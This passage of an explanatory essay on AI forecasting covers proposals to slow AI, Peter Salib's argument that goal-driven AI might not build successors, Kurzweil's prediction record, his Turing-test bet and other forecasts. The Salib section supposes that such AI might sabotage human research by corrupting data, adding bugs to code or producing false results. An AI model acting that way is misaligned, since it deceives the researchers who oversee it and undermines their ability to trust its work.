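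A longer slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was complying. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models (roughly, how badly they predict the next piece of text) has improved over time, and proposed that companies use this to measure their pace. Perplexity is precise and hard to dispute, but it covers only the first stage of training, and much recent progress has come from later stages.

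Noahpinion doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much. If AI reaches some threshold and then starts improving explosively, halving the speed of progress would delay that point from 2032 to perhaps 2037. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would still fall behind as soon as the explosion began. Vinge argued in 1993 that even a ban would fail, because each advance offers such a large advantage that someone else would make it first.

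This argument assumes that an explosion begins at a fixed level of capability. If the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests, progress depends on more chips and money from outside. Limiting those would slow AI for as long as the limit lasted. Five years is also a substantial delay if people use it to prepare, though Noahpinion is probably right that competitors would find a complete halt very hard to enforce.

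### Would AI systems build their own successors?

The legal scholar Peter Salib suggests in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems might themselves slow progress by not building more capable AI. He extends the familiar argument that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could endanger the humans who made it. An AI with goals of its own would run the same risk if it made a more capable AI, which could become a rival with different goals and a greater ability to achieve them. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how such a system would act.

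Salib argues that an AI can't count on avoiding the risk by giving its successor the same goal, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer specifies. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to gather every key it could find. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI training a successor would face the same problem, and it couldn't simply copy its own learned goals, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

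The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to recognise this risk, to improve itself, and to give a successor the right goals. Salib thinks this order is the most likely, because each ability seems harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until people or machines solve that last problem. He adds that AI systems might cooperate better than rival companies do, for example by showing each other their code.

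No such plateau has appeared. AI systems now routinely help to build their successors, and Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Salib could reply that this isn't self-improvement in his sense, since people direct the work and the systems may have no lasting goals to protect. That reply makes his argument much less relevant to the present feedback loop, which needs only AI systems that do as people ask. The restraint he describes would begin only once AI systems had goals that they put ahead of their instructions.

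Even then, the slowdown might not be welcome. Salib suggests that such systems could also try to stop humans from building better AI by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. Outsiders might struggle to tell a sabotaged laboratory from one that had run out of good ideas.

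## How have Kurzweil's forecasts fared, and what do other forecasters expect?

Kurzweil has published dated forecasts since the 1980s, so his method can be tested before 2045. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the mid-1980s, he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail, and its forecasts for the first two years can already be checked.

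### Kurzweil's own score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total. According to Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, people often repeat this figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He argued that his book made forecasts for whole decades rather than single years, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. For example, he had expected the top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine had about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. A three-year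 delay is a fairly small error for a forecast made in the 1990s.

Kurzweil counted other predictions as correct only by reading them generously. He had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids and a jacket with pockets for gadgets. He had also expected people to have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He reached nearly a dozen by including a desk printer, and added that new processors had several cores, each of which he counted as a computer.

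### What independent graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the existing ratings and organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he counted 172 predictions for 2009 in the same book and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people volunteered, and one of them rated all 172. A colleague recruited a second group through a volunteering website, and this group rated the predictions more harshly.

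In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers called 52 percent false and another 15 percent weakly false.

| Grader | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
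| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded from the first exercise that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for claims this specific, but he had no way to calculate what share would come true by chance. The predictions also aren't independent. If chips keep improving, forecasts about laptops, phones and supercomputers tend to come true together.

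Kurzweil's record is clearly worse for 2019 than for 2009. Perhaps he foresees the right things but dates them about ten years too early, or perhaps everything takes twice as long as he expects. The first explanation implies that most of his predictions for 2019 will be true by 2029, and the second implies 2039. In 2005 he forecast a singularity for 2045. A ten-year delay would move it to 2055, and progress at half the speed would move it to 2085. Neither pattern is well established, and some predictions come true for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019, and both briefly did in 2020 because of the pandemic.

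### Why graders disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but local roads would be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had to mark the first half false and the second half true. A forecaster could raise his score this way by adding a safe statement to every bold one. Graders who treat a compound prediction as a single claim risk understating a forecaster's accuracy instead. One reader who required every part to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent.

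Forecasts that use ordinary words can be just as hard to judge. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. This was false in 2009 if "portable computer" meant a laptop, but he counted music players, cameras and phones, which made it true. Similarly, he defended his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that some military units used them and that he had never said they would be common.

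IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines a bolder prediction from a 2005 talk: "By 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil meant they would be small enough to hide in clothing and surroundings, and he expected images written to the retina to provide full-immersion virtual reality. Tiny processors were everywhere by 2010, but so were visible computers, and hardly anyone in his audience would have recognised 2010 from his description.

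### Better on computing than on bodies

Kurzweil did best on software. By 2019, as he had predicted, people could dictate to their phones, read automatic captions and hold simple conversations through translation apps, though none of this looked likely given the speech and translation methods of 1999. He also expected large neural networks to be widely used, and they were. He did less well on hardware. He thought carbon nanotube lattices would be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. His forecast of computing per dollar for 2023 was about twenty times too high.

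Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality were his least accurate. The 34 people who graded his predictions for 2019 were unanimous on five, all of which they judged false. These included predictions that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether someone was really in the room, and that people would often prefer simulated touch to physical contact.

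Kurzweil expected average life expectancy to exceed 100 years by 2019. In the United States, it was about 79 that year. He correctly predicted that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would not be practical in 2009, but it then advanced much more slowly than he expected. He now forecasts that in the early 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to remote computers. As of 2026, no such robot is close to being used.

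His predictions about society have a mixed record. In 1999 he predicted continuous economic expansion until 2009, apart from occasional corrections, but the decade ended with the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. The graders thought his most accurate statement about 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. They also gave him high marks for predicting that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption, which was less obvious in 1999. The law of accelerating returns contributed little to either success.

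Of Kurzweil's two main forecasts, human-level AI by 2029 depends mostly on computing and software, where his predictions have done relatively well. The other, a singularity in 2045, also depends on medicine and nanotechnology, where he has usually predicted advances far too early.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen charity.

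Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours on each, so a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may lie about themselves. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates by how human they seem, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

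A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges. A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. This could matter because meeting the second condition depends partly on luck. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people at all, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places. It must come first or second, so it would meet the condition about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour.

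*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a much shorter version of the test, whose first results appeared in 2025. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. Some language models received detailed instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

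| System | Length | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

If interrogators couldn't tell a machine from a human, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than that, which means it matched their idea of a person more closely than the real people did.

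These experiments don't settle the bet. Its two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the longest conversation in the experiments, and the interrogators were students and paid online volunteers. They mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the five-minute games. Those who said something bizarre, or told the machine to ignore its instructions, were right most often. Judges picked by the committee would surely try both. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest testing for an hour or more with expert interrogators. But companies have released much more capable models since GPT-5.

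It's also less clear now than in 2002 what passing the test would prove. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by displaying knowledge. When Kurzweil chose the test, he thought only a machine with full human intelligence could pass it. He could now win the bet with a machine that can't do many people's jobs.

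Kurzweil hasn't claimed success early. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot unconvincing and expected a long period of dubious claims. In a film he made about the singularity, a machine fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil argued that his vision would then have been essentially correct, even though Kapor would have won their bet.

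In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85 percent chance that a computer would pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet. Metaculus users' median date for a computer passing a long test with informed, adversarial judges was April 2029, less than a year before the deadline.

### The same dates in 2026

Kurzweil, who is 78, hasn't moved either date. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029, and that merging with it could multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In March, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that people would solve the problem of ageing in the next five to ten years, but it didn't report when he said it.

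Kurzweil gave no dates in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, but argued that AI is already an extension of people, because people created it, and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". If using AI counts as merging with it, the merger has begun. But this is a much weaker claim than the one about robots in the brain, and anyone grading his forecast in 2045 would have to decide which one he meant.

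### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasts of advanced AI range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they describe different things.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2030. Within a few months, both had moved their dates up by about a year and a half, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

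Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The first is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that passes a short Turing test, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game. The second is about a stronger version, which has to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The survey used a demanding definition: AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

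AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents, in 2023. It asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI does all coding at a leading AI company | 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AI does all coding at a leading AI company | 2030 |
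| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
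| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance, so the date by which such AI has an even chance of arriving is somewhat later than 2050.

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about surveys. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers placed the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. The gap suggests that many of them had no settled view to report, though the word "occupation" may have made them think of different obstacles.

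### From human-level AI to a singularity

None of the events in the table is a singularity. For a singularity to follow from automated coding, AI would also have to choose the research and judge the results, the returns to research would have to be high enough, and the gains would have to spread beyond software. A date for automated coding is therefore the earliest that Good's intelligence explosion could happen by this route, not an estimate of when it will.

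AI Impacts asked researchers to assess the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and development, would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Slightly more than half gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. In the previous survey, in 2022, the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technology would improve ten times as fast within two years of human-level machines, and an 80 percent chance within thirty.

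These answers show how much the extra step matters. Someone who gives human-level machines a 50 percent chance by 2047, and a tenfold speed-up a 20 percent chance within the following two years, should give the whole sequence a chance of

0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent

Allowing thirty years for the speed-up raises this to 40 percent. So the typical researcher in these surveys seems to have expected a transformation roughly like the one Kurzweil describes, but probably later than he does and much less suddenly than Good did.

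### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Sceptics have suggested that such dates are based more on hope than on evidence. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who wanted to upload their minds into computers expected this to become possible around the time they turned 70. The journalist Joel Garreau saw a similar hope among believers in the singularity. In 2007 Kevin Kelly wrote that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive to benefit from it, and he named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law after them.

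If the law holds, people should usually predict a year shortly before the one in which they can expect to die. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tested this on a collection of dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such cluster. The gaps between predicted year and expected death varied widely, and many people predicted AI for long after they could expect to die.

They found instead that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when people made them, and that experts did much the same as everyone else. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that nobody will check soon.

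The test isn't quite fair to Maes, whose colleagues were hoping for immortality. Many people who predict human-level AI don't expect it to save them from death, and some expect it to kill them, so any wishful thinking among those hoping for immortality would be hard to detect in the whole group.

Kurzweil fits the law only in part. He was 57 when he published the 2045 date, and an American man of that age could expect to live another 23 years, until about 2028. He would be 97 in 2045. His forecasts about ageing fit the law much better, since a cure within five to ten years would arrive while he was in his eighties, and he needs one to see the singularity. The second pattern doesn't fit him at all, because he has kept the 2029 date since 1999. That forecast was once thirty years away and is now three years away and easy to check.

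A forecaster's hopeful motive is a reason to give less weight to their confidence and more to the evidence behind the date, but it wouldn't make the date wrong.

### Experts have been wrong in both directions

Experts have often underestimated recent AI progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. They expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was 50 percent. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI specialists gave AI a 9 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute thinks the median expert on its 2026 panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

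Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year can't have been very reliable, though the change brought it closer to Kurzweil's.

Older mistakes were mostly in the other direction, with forecasters expecting progress too soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field. The organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI now helps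 to read many scans, but hospitals are still short of radiologists.

The recent underestimates were of test scores, while Hinton's overestimate was about a job that involves dealing with patients, unusual cases and legal responsibility. Forecasters could make both mistakes at once, by expecting automated coding later than it arrives and the transformation of ordinary life sooner than it happens.
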